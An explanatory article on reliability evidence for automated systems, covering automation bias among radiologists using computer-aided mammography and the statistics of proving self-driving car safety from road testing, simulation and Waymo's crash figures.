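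The main weakness is that the two studies used different readers. Alberdi and colleagues planned the second study after seeing the results of the first, so they could not assign readers at random. They considered the groups equivalent in experience and qualifications. The aided group had more radiologists, 12 of 20 against 6 of 19, which should have helped it if it made any difference. The set was also artificial, with far more cancers and computer failures than a clinic would see. The experiment is good evidence that missing marks can mislead skilled readers, but it cannot show how often this happens in ordinary screening.

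Psychologists call this automation bias, the tendency to make errors when a computer's advice is wrong or missing. Kathleen Mosier, Linda Skitka and their colleagues had found it in pilots using a flight simulator, and then in students doing similar tasks. The readers' extra misses were errors of omission, in which a person fails to act because the computer gave no warning. Following a wrong instruction is called an error of commission.

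### An average that hides opposite effects

The 50-reader trial found no significant effect, which may seem odd if missing marks can do so much harm. In *How to discriminate between computer-aided and computer-hindered decisions*, Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues (2013) re-examined the trial's data with a method that accounted for the readers' skill and the cancers' difficulty. They warned that computer aids can make decisions worse and that common assessment methods may miss this effect.

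Suppose that, with the aid, 40 readers each recall two more cancers in every hundred and the other ten each recall eight fewer. The average does not change, but the aid has helped most readers a little and harmed a few considerably. Similarly, a gain on easy cancers can offset a loss on difficult ones. This example is invented, but the group reported in 2009 that, in their mammography work, the aid reduced errors by some readers on some cases and increased errors by some readers on other cases.

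Dividing 50 readers by skill leaves small groups, so a clinic would want to see such a pattern again in new readers before acting on it. If the pattern appears again, the clinic could give the aid only to the readers it helps, or set it differently for different people. City Research Online, the university's repository, lists a 2021 follow-up by Gadala, Strigini and Ayton on adjusting the alerting threshold to the user and the task. An aid could also be unfair to some patients, since it might lower the risk for the average woman but raise it for women of a particular age or ethnic group.

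### Why computer support can make decisions worse

Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues (2009) argued in *Why are people's decisions sometimes worse with computer support?* that complacency is only one of several causes of automation bias, and that some readers made such errors while saying that they distrusted the tool. Complacency, in which people trust the machine too much and stop paying attention, is the usual explanation. Designers who believe it will respond with training and warnings.

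They described three ways an alerting tool can lead its user to miss something. The user may search less thoroughly. He or she may treat the marks as a diagnosis, for instance by dropping a planned recall because the computer had not marked the feature, although the trial's procedure forbade this. The user may also start to demand stronger evidence before acting on anything the computer has not marked.

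Each of these can happen without excessive trust. ImageChecker placed about two marks on every case, nearly all of them false, and dismissing false marks takes time that the reader could have spent searching. The reader can also dismiss a real cancer because its mark appears among several obviously false ones. Stricter judgement can also be a sensible response. A screening service can follow up only so many recalls, so if the marks prompt readers to recall more women, they have to recall fewer of the other women. They may find more cancers overall and still miss some that they would have caught without the marks.

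It can also be reasonable for a reader to be reassured by an unmarked film. Suppose that 1% of screened women have cancer, and that the computer leaves 7% of the cancers and 30% of the normal cases unmarked, roughly as ImageChecker did in the trial. A woman whose films have no marks then has about one chance in 400 of having cancer, so a busy reader has good reason to spend less time on her films. In the 2004 experiment, however, nine of the 27 unmarked cases were cancers, so the same habit would have failed badly there.

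The right remedy depends on the cause. A hospital might require readers to record a provisional decision before they see the marks. That should stop them from cutting the search short, but it takes time, and it will do little if the problem is that they have become stricter about unmarked features. Alberdi and colleagues inferred these causes from their own studies and from earlier psychology, and they said their list was probably incomplete. The experiments do not show how many of the extra misses came from each cause.

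Strigini returned to the subject in a 2026 workshop paper, *Not only overreliance*. As the title indicates, it argues that when people make the same errors as the computer, there are causes besides excessive trust. Overreliance remains the more common concern. ORCAS 2026, a workshop on the safety risks of relying on AI, described it as operators accepting AI outputs uncritically, monitoring less or deferring too much. The workshop also noted that the European Union's AI Act requires meaningful human oversight, but that there is little guidance on the risks of reliance. If the 2009 explanation is right, guidance aimed only at reducing trust will not address several of the causes.

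ImageChecker is now obsolete, and its successors may have different effects. *Evaluation of the Applicability of an Overseas-Trained Artificial Intelligence System for Mammography* (2026) reports a Japanese test in which an AI system detected 100 of 127 cancers and correctly cleared 493 of 549 breasts without cancer. These figures are for the AI working alone, so they help to estimate $m(x)$ in the 2003 model but give no information about $t(x)$.

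A large trial that assigns women at random to screening with or without AI can show whether readers and AI together find more cancers on average, and how many extra recalls they cause. It is less suited to finding out what readers do when the AI is wrong, because the AI's misses are rare and many come to light only when a woman later develops symptoms. Studying how readers respond to those misses requires an experiment like the one in 2004, with a current system and readers assigned at random.

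### Safety drivers and disengagements

In a test car, the computer drives and a safety driver acts as the backup, watching the road and taking over if the automation seems about to go wrong. A disengagement is a switch from automated driving to the human driver during a test. California requires companies that test on its public roads to report their disengagements every year, and people have been tempted to use the published counts as a measure of safety.

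*Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019), by Zhao, Robu, Strigini and colleagues, examined what one can properly learn from disengagement counts. The team used 51 months of data from Waymo, formerly Google's self-driving car project, with 528 disengagements. The reports gave only monthly totals, so the team spread each month's disengagements at random over that month's miles, and repeated this to see whether the results depended on the random placement.

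Zhao and colleagues then applied eight reliability growth models of the kind Littlewood and Strigini had examined in 1993. After each disengagement, they used each model to predict, from the record so far, how many miles the car would drive before the next one. The models' predictions differed, as they usually do. The researchers compared each model's earlier predictions with what had actually happened, rather than judging which model had the most plausible assumptions, because plausibility has been a poor guide in the past.

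A well-calibrated model gives probabilities that match the observed frequencies. If it repeatedly gives a 30% chance that the next disengagement will come within a certain distance, the disengagement should come within that distance about 30% of the time. If that happens half the time instead, the forecasts have been too optimistic, and the analyst can correct the next one by the same amount. Most of the models were clearly biased towards optimism or pessimism, and this correction, called recalibration, removed much of the bias and brought their forecasts closer together.

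A forecast can be well calibrated, or right on average, and still be too vague to use, so the team also compared the probabilities that different models had given to the observed distances. Towards the end of the data, four of the recalibrated models performed about equally well, and better than a fifth, more optimistic one. Their best estimate was that the car had an even chance of driving 7,000 to 8,000 miles before its next disengagement.

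That is a forecast of how often drivers will take over, not of how often the car will be in danger. The count rises when a nervous driver takes over although the car would have coped, and falls when a driver fails to notice a danger. Two companies with equally safe cars could therefore report very different numbers if they gave their drivers different instructions.

Zhao and colleagues thought that better automation would most likely also make drivers less able to step in when needed, because they would trust the car more and follow the traffic less closely. In an invented example, a car gets into 100 dangerous situations, and the driver deals with 95 of them. After the developers improve the car, it gets into only 40 over the same distance, but the driver, who now has little to do, deals with only 32. Disengagements have fallen by two-thirds, from 95 to 32, while the dangerous situations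 that nobody dealt with have risen from five to eight. Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli's safety monitor had a similar problem with a retrained system, though the monitor itself stayed the same. The Waymo data cannot show whether drivers became less effective in this way, because the data record only the occasions when control passed to the driver.

Zhao and colleagues also warned that treating disengagements as a measure of safety gives companies a reason to reduce disengagements instead of danger. A company could reduce disengagements by telling its drivers to wait longer before taking over.

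Even if every disengagement were a failure of the car, the trend would be weak evidence about the latest version. Companies update the software during testing, and a single bad update can break the trend. A growth model can't reflect a bad update until the next failure, which may be a crash. Its good record over hundreds of earlier predictions gives little assurance about the most important one, made just after an update.

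An occasional wrong forecast does much less harm when planning tests. A test manager who wants to see 50 more disengagements needs to know roughly how many miles the cars will have to drive. Disengagements are frequent enough for the manager to check the forecasts regularly against the results and recalibrate them. Zhao and colleagues considered growth models practical for this purpose, but unsuitable for deciding whether a car meets a requirement that serious failures be very rare.

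## What road testing can and cannot prove about a self-driving car

The most direct evidence that a self-driving car rarely kills anyone is a long distance driven without a death. Crashes on American roads killed 32,719 people in 2013, or 1.09 for every 100 million miles driven. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation applied the classical bound for failure-free tests to that rate. They calculated that a self-driving car would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that it is no deadlier than human drivers. A fleet of 100 cars, running day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour, would take about twelve and a half years to cover that distance.

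Real cars will sometimes crash, and regulators may want to know more than whether a car matches the average driver. The distances then grow quickly:

| What the test should show, with 95% confidence | Miles needed for deaths | Miles needed for reported injuries |
|---|---|---|
| The rate is no higher than the human one, if none occur in the test | 275 million | 3.9 million |
| The rate to within 20%, for a car about as safe as human drivers | 8.8 billion | 125 million |
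| A car that is 20% safer than human drivers really is safer | 11 billion | 161 million |

In the last row, the test has an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. Reported injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so a company can have good evidence about injuries long before it has any about deaths.

The human rate also changes, and was 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles in 1994. In a 2021 talk, *Trustworthy quantitative arguments for the safety of AVs*, Strigini said that the average includes drunk drivers, and that some people want cars 10 to 100 times safer than that. Even for a car that only has to match the average, he said, "operational testing alone cannot give confidence of safety over longer future operation". He cited the 1993 paper to show that this was already known. Assessors therefore have to use everything they know before the driving starts, and he warned that the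 task may be very hard even then.

### Using what engineers know before the test

A standard Bayesian calculation needs a complete prior, which assigns a probability to every possible fatality rate. Hardly anyone could justify such a prior, so analysts often pick one that is mathematically convenient. When a test produces no deaths, the answer depends heavily on which prior they picked.

In conservative Bayesian inference, assessors state only the beliefs they can defend. The analyst then finds the least favourable conclusion among all the priors consistent with those beliefs. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), a group that included Strigini, applied the method to cars in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*. Let $p$ be the fatality rate per mile that a company wants to claim, $\varepsilon$ a stricter rate that its engineers aimed for, and $\theta$ the assessor's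 confidence, before any road testing, that they achieved it. After $n$ miles without a fatal crash, the confidence that the rate is at most $p$ is no lower than

$$\frac{\theta(1-\varepsilon)^n}{\theta(1-\varepsilon)^n + (1-\theta)(1-p)^n}.$$

The prior behind this formula is as unhelpful as the assessor's beliefs allow. If the engineers met their goal, they only just met it, and the rate is exactly $\varepsilon$. If they missed it, the rate is just above $p$, which makes the car unacceptable but as hard as possible to distinguish from an acceptable one. For small rates, reaching confidence $c$ takes about

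$$n = \frac{1}{p-\varepsilon}\,\ln\frac{c\,(1-\theta)}{(1-c)\,\theta}$$

miles. Zhao and colleagues set $p$ at the human rate and $\varepsilon$ a hundred times lower. An assessor who is 90% confident that the engineers met the goal then needs 69 million miles without a death for 95% confidence, a quarter of the RAND figure. With only 10% confidence, the distance is 476 million miles. At even odds the formula gives 273 million, almost the same as RAND's result.

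The saving is justified only if $\theta$ is. Zhao and colleagues suggest that $\theta$ could come mainly from a safety monitor that does not use machine learning and is simple enough for engineers to verify by conventional means. An assessor could start from the share of similarly verified systems that turned out to have no dangerous faults, lower it to allow for doubts about the data, and raise it again after failure-free simulation. But 90% confidence that a car is a hundred times safer than human drivers is a strong belief to hold before the car has driven on a public road. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that supporting such beliefs needs more research, and Strigini said in his talk that claims this strong were "not commonly believable as of now".

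No distance of safe driving can support a claim that the rate is below $\varepsilon$. The assessor is 90% confident that the rate is at most $\varepsilon$, but has not said how far below it might be. One prior that fits this belief puts the whole 90% at $\varepsilon$ itself. Under that prior, a rate below $\varepsilon$ has probability zero, and that probability stays zero however far the car drives safely.

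A single death greatly increases the distance required. The least favourable prior now puts the 90% at the lowest physically possible rate, because the death counts most heavily against a car that would almost never kill anyone. Zhao and colleagues set this floor at $10^{-15}$ per mile, to allow for events such as a tyre failing on a highway. With $\theta$ at 0.9, their theorem then requires about 1.56 billion miles in total to show that the car matches human drivers, more than 22 times the distance required without a death. A floor of $10^{-12}$ would reduce the total to about 920 million miles, so the assessor has to defend the floor as well as $\theta$.

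After 43 deaths, the method requires 79 billion miles to support a claim that the car's fatality rate is 20% below that of human drivers, compared with about 5 billion in the RAND analysis. Zhao and colleagues defend the difference as protection against hidden optimism. The extra mileage seems excessive, because 43 deaths are enough to estimate the rate directly, and nobody would still believe that the car almost never kills.

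What an assessor can conclude from road testing also depends on how detailed the records are. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) models a monitor that can fail either by missing a danger or by intervening needlessly. Until the monitor fails, it makes no difference whether the log can distinguish the two types of failure. After one failure, an assessor who does not know its type can regain 95% confidence with a finite amount of further safe operation, while one who does know may need about a thousand times as much. Under weaker prior beliefs, the assessor who knows the type can never regain that confidence, because a good monitor might practically never fail in that way. An assessor whose log omits the failure type can therefore make an over-optimistic claim even while trying to be careful.

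### New software and new cities

All these figures depend on the car and its surroundings staying the same, but companies keep updating their software and moving into new cities. Strigini said in his talk that it seems crazy to treat an upgraded car as if it had no record at all. That leaves the question of how much evidence the old record provides about the upgraded car's safety.

In the 2020 paper by Zhao and colleagues, how much the old version's miles count depends on the assessor's confidence that the new version is no worse. If the assessor is certain, they count in full. If the old version has driven 69 million safe miles and the assessor is 99% confident, the new version must still drive about 19 million miles without a death. At 80% confidence, it must drive about 170 million. The same figures apply to an unchanged car in a new city. The claim is always that the car is as safe as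 human drivers, although one sentence in the paper mistakenly has "100 times safer".

The last figure is higher than the 69 million miles needed for a test from scratch because that test relied on 90% confidence that the car itself met the strict goal. Here the assessor has that confidence only in the old version, and an 80% belief that the new one is no worse is a weak substitute.

The old version's record can't remove this doubt, because a long safe record is also what one would expect in the least favourable case, where the old version was extremely safe and the update made it worse. Under the formula, with 99% confidence in the update, the new version can skip road testing once the old one has driven about 93 million safe miles, but with 80% confidence no number of safe miles by the old version is enough.

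### Deploying cars before the proof is complete

Only a large fleet can drive hundreds of millions of miles in a reasonable time, and a company is unlikely to build one before it can carry passengers. There is also an argument that waiting leads to more deaths. In RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017), Nidhi Kalra and David Groves used a model to compare 500 possible futures. In one, cars that are 10% safer than human drivers go on sale in 2020, become about 90% safer by 2035, and save 1.1 million American lives by 2070. If regulators hold them back until they are nearly perfect in 2040, they save 580,000. Early introduction saved more lives in the long run in every future the researchers examined.

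The example assumes that the cars are 10% safer at launch, which is very hard to know. Demonstrating a death rate 10% below the human one would take about 51 billion miles of driving, by Kalra and Paddock's formula. Kalra said that there was no accepted way to tell when a car had reached a given level of safety, and that a public backlash after a crash could stop the industry. RAND disclosed that her spouse was president of Nuro, a self-driving vehicle company, and said that he had no influence on the work.

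A regulator who accepts early deployment still has to decide how fast the fleet may grow. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022) addressed this in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation*. They asked how much longer the fleet can operate before the chance of a mishap exceeds an agreed limit, rather than seeking a guarantee for its whole lifetime. They call this further period the confidence horizon. If an assessor starts out 92% confident that the vehicles contain no dangerous design fault, then after any amount of driving without a mishap, the assessor can be 95% confident that the fleet will complete another five times that amount without one. Further driving without a mishap lengthens the record and extends the horizon.

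A growing fleet reaches its horizon sooner. If new vehicles enter service at a constant rate, total operation grows with the square of time, so reaching six times the operation takes only $\sqrt{6}$, or about 2.45, times as long. After one year, the horizon is about 1.45 years away, compared with five years for a fleet of constant size. In one example, five vehicles run for two years, which gives them a horizon of ten years. If the company then adds ten vehicles a month, the horizon drops to ten months. If it instead adds three a month for the first year, the horizon never drops below about 15 months.

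Bishop and colleagues consider the method best suited to simple vehicles in controlled places, such as a heavy truck in a mine. For cars on public roads, it works only in early operation and between software updates. A single mishap also destroys all the confidence gained. They consider this reasonable at first, because one serious accident in the first 100,000 kilometres would be alarming in a car that should have fewer than one in 100 million. Later, even an acceptably safe car will have accidents, so the method no longer works.

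To be 95% confident that the fleet will safely do a hundred times as much driving as it already has, the assessor must have been about 95% confident in its safety before it started. If that confidence was misplaced, other road users bear the risk. In *New systems, inevitable doubt, actual risk*, Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2023) recommended controlling the risk of the whole fleet and monitoring it strictly, because the argument that persuaded the regulator may be wrong.

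### Testing on chosen situations

In scenario-based testing, developers put the car through situations they have chosen, often dangerous ones and usually in a simulator, so they do not have to wait for such situations to occur on the road. In *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing*, Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025), including Strigini, compared this with testing on situations as they occur in real driving, and asked which method leaves the car safer after the same number of tests.

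In their simplest model, the car has one fault, and engineers remove it as soon as a test exposes it. If the fault is equally likely to show up in every class of situation, chosen tests do better than ordinary driving only if they provoke it more often. If the fault can show up in only one class, the result depends on how common that class is.

In an invented example, a team has 10,000 tests to spread over 100 classes of driving situation, and a fault causes a failure in 2% of the situations in one class. If the team gives each class 100 tests, it has an 87% chance of finding the fault. If the class makes up only 0.1% of real driving, 10,000 random tests from ordinary driving will include it about ten times and have only an 18% chance of finding the fault. If it makes up 10%, they will include it about 1,000 times and almost certainly find the fault. Ordinary driving is therefore better than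 chosen tests at exposing the faults that would cause the most failures, but worse at exposing faults in rare situations.

Finding faults does not by itself measure the remaining risk. A team can test every class of driving situation on its list and still not know how often the car will crash. To estimate the crash rate, the team has to multiply the failure probability in each class by that class's share of real driving and add up the results. Those shares are hard to estimate, and they change with every new road or set of roadworks.

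The value of simulated tests also depends on the simulator's accuracy. Zhao and colleagues propose running similar situations on the road and in the simulator and checking whether the two failure rates agree within a set tolerance. In their invented example, a car has 17 near misses in 500 road situations (3.4%) and 45 in 2,000 simulated ones (2.25%). They require 95% confidence that the two rates differ by no more than two percentage points, but the data give only 83%. Doubling the number of simulated situations raises this to 91%, which is still too low. After engineers improve the simulator, the car has 58 near misses in 2,000 simulated situations (2.9%), and the simulator narrowly passes.

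If a simulator fails this check, probably either the simulator is inaccurate or the road sample is unrepresentative. Passing is much weaker evidence, because the two rates can agree even if the failures are completely different. The check is almost useless for deaths, because 500 situations on the road would almost certainly include none, so a simulator that never produced a fatal crash would pass. Zhao and colleagues say that trust in a simulator also has to come from the quality of its physical models and its development, and they leave the mathematics of combining that evidence with test results to future work.

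### Waymo's record

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven about 271 million miles without a human driver, almost exactly the distance in the RAND calculation. Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026) quotes Waymo's claim that its cars had 841 fewer injury-causing crashes than human drivers would have had. Loupia (2026) reports in *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* that the difference was larger for pedestrians and cyclists.

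The two numbers imply about 185 injury crashes, compared with roughly 1,026 for human drivers. With that many crashes, chance alone could shift the 82% reduction by only about three percentage points either way. The figure for human drivers is less certain. It implies 3.8 injury crashes per million miles, about five times the national rate of 0.77 reported injuries that Kalra and Paddock used. A higher rate is reasonable for city streets, and official counts miss many injuries, but the size of the reduction depends on which rate is used.

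TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports that an independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, covering about 50 million miles, also found a large advantage. Waymo's cars had 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers. The average may not apply everywhere, since Carscoops' *Waymo Crashes 68% Less Than Humans, Then You Reach Austin* (2026) describes Austin as an exception.

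None of these figures is a death rate. Fewer injuries make fewer deaths likely, because Waymo's remaining injury crashes would have to be more than five times as deadly as human drivers' for its cars to be as deadly overall. The company's claim in Carscoops' *Waymo Says Its Cars Are Involved In 95% Fewer Serious Crashes* (2026) also suggests fewer deaths. But at the 2013 rate, human drivers would have caused only about three deaths in 271 million miles, so there is little direct evidence about deaths.

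The result also depends on which fatal crashes are counted. Suppose a speeding driver hits a line of stopped cars, one of them an empty robotaxi, and kills someone in another car. Kalra and Paddock's human rate includes every death, whoever was at fault. Bishop and colleagues, in the bootstrapping paper, count only mishaps that the self-driving design causes, so they would leave this one out. A company that leaves out such crashes for its own cars should not compare its fatality rate with a human rate that includes them. With so few deaths, a single crash can change the conclusion. If $\theta$ is 0.9, the conservative formula gives more than 99% confidence that the car is at least as safe as human drivers after 271 million miles with no deaths, but almost no confidence if there was one death.

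Both results come from treating the 271 million miles as the record of one unchanging car, but Waymo's cars drove those miles with many software versions and in several cities. The miles are good evidence about what the cars have done so far. They are evidence about the version now on the road only to the extent that someone can show the updates have not made it worse.

A new restriction on where the cars may drive would raise the same problem. Suppose a regulator bars them from freeways because some have driven into a construction closure without hitting anything. Those incidents would not appear in an injury count.

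Leaving the freeways would also change the mix of driving. Freeways usually have fewer crashes per mile than city streets, but the crashes happen at higher speeds, so leaving them could raise the injury rate per mile while lowering the risk of causing a death. If the cars later returned to the freeways with corrected software, the company would need to argue separately that the change in software and the change in roads were each for the better.
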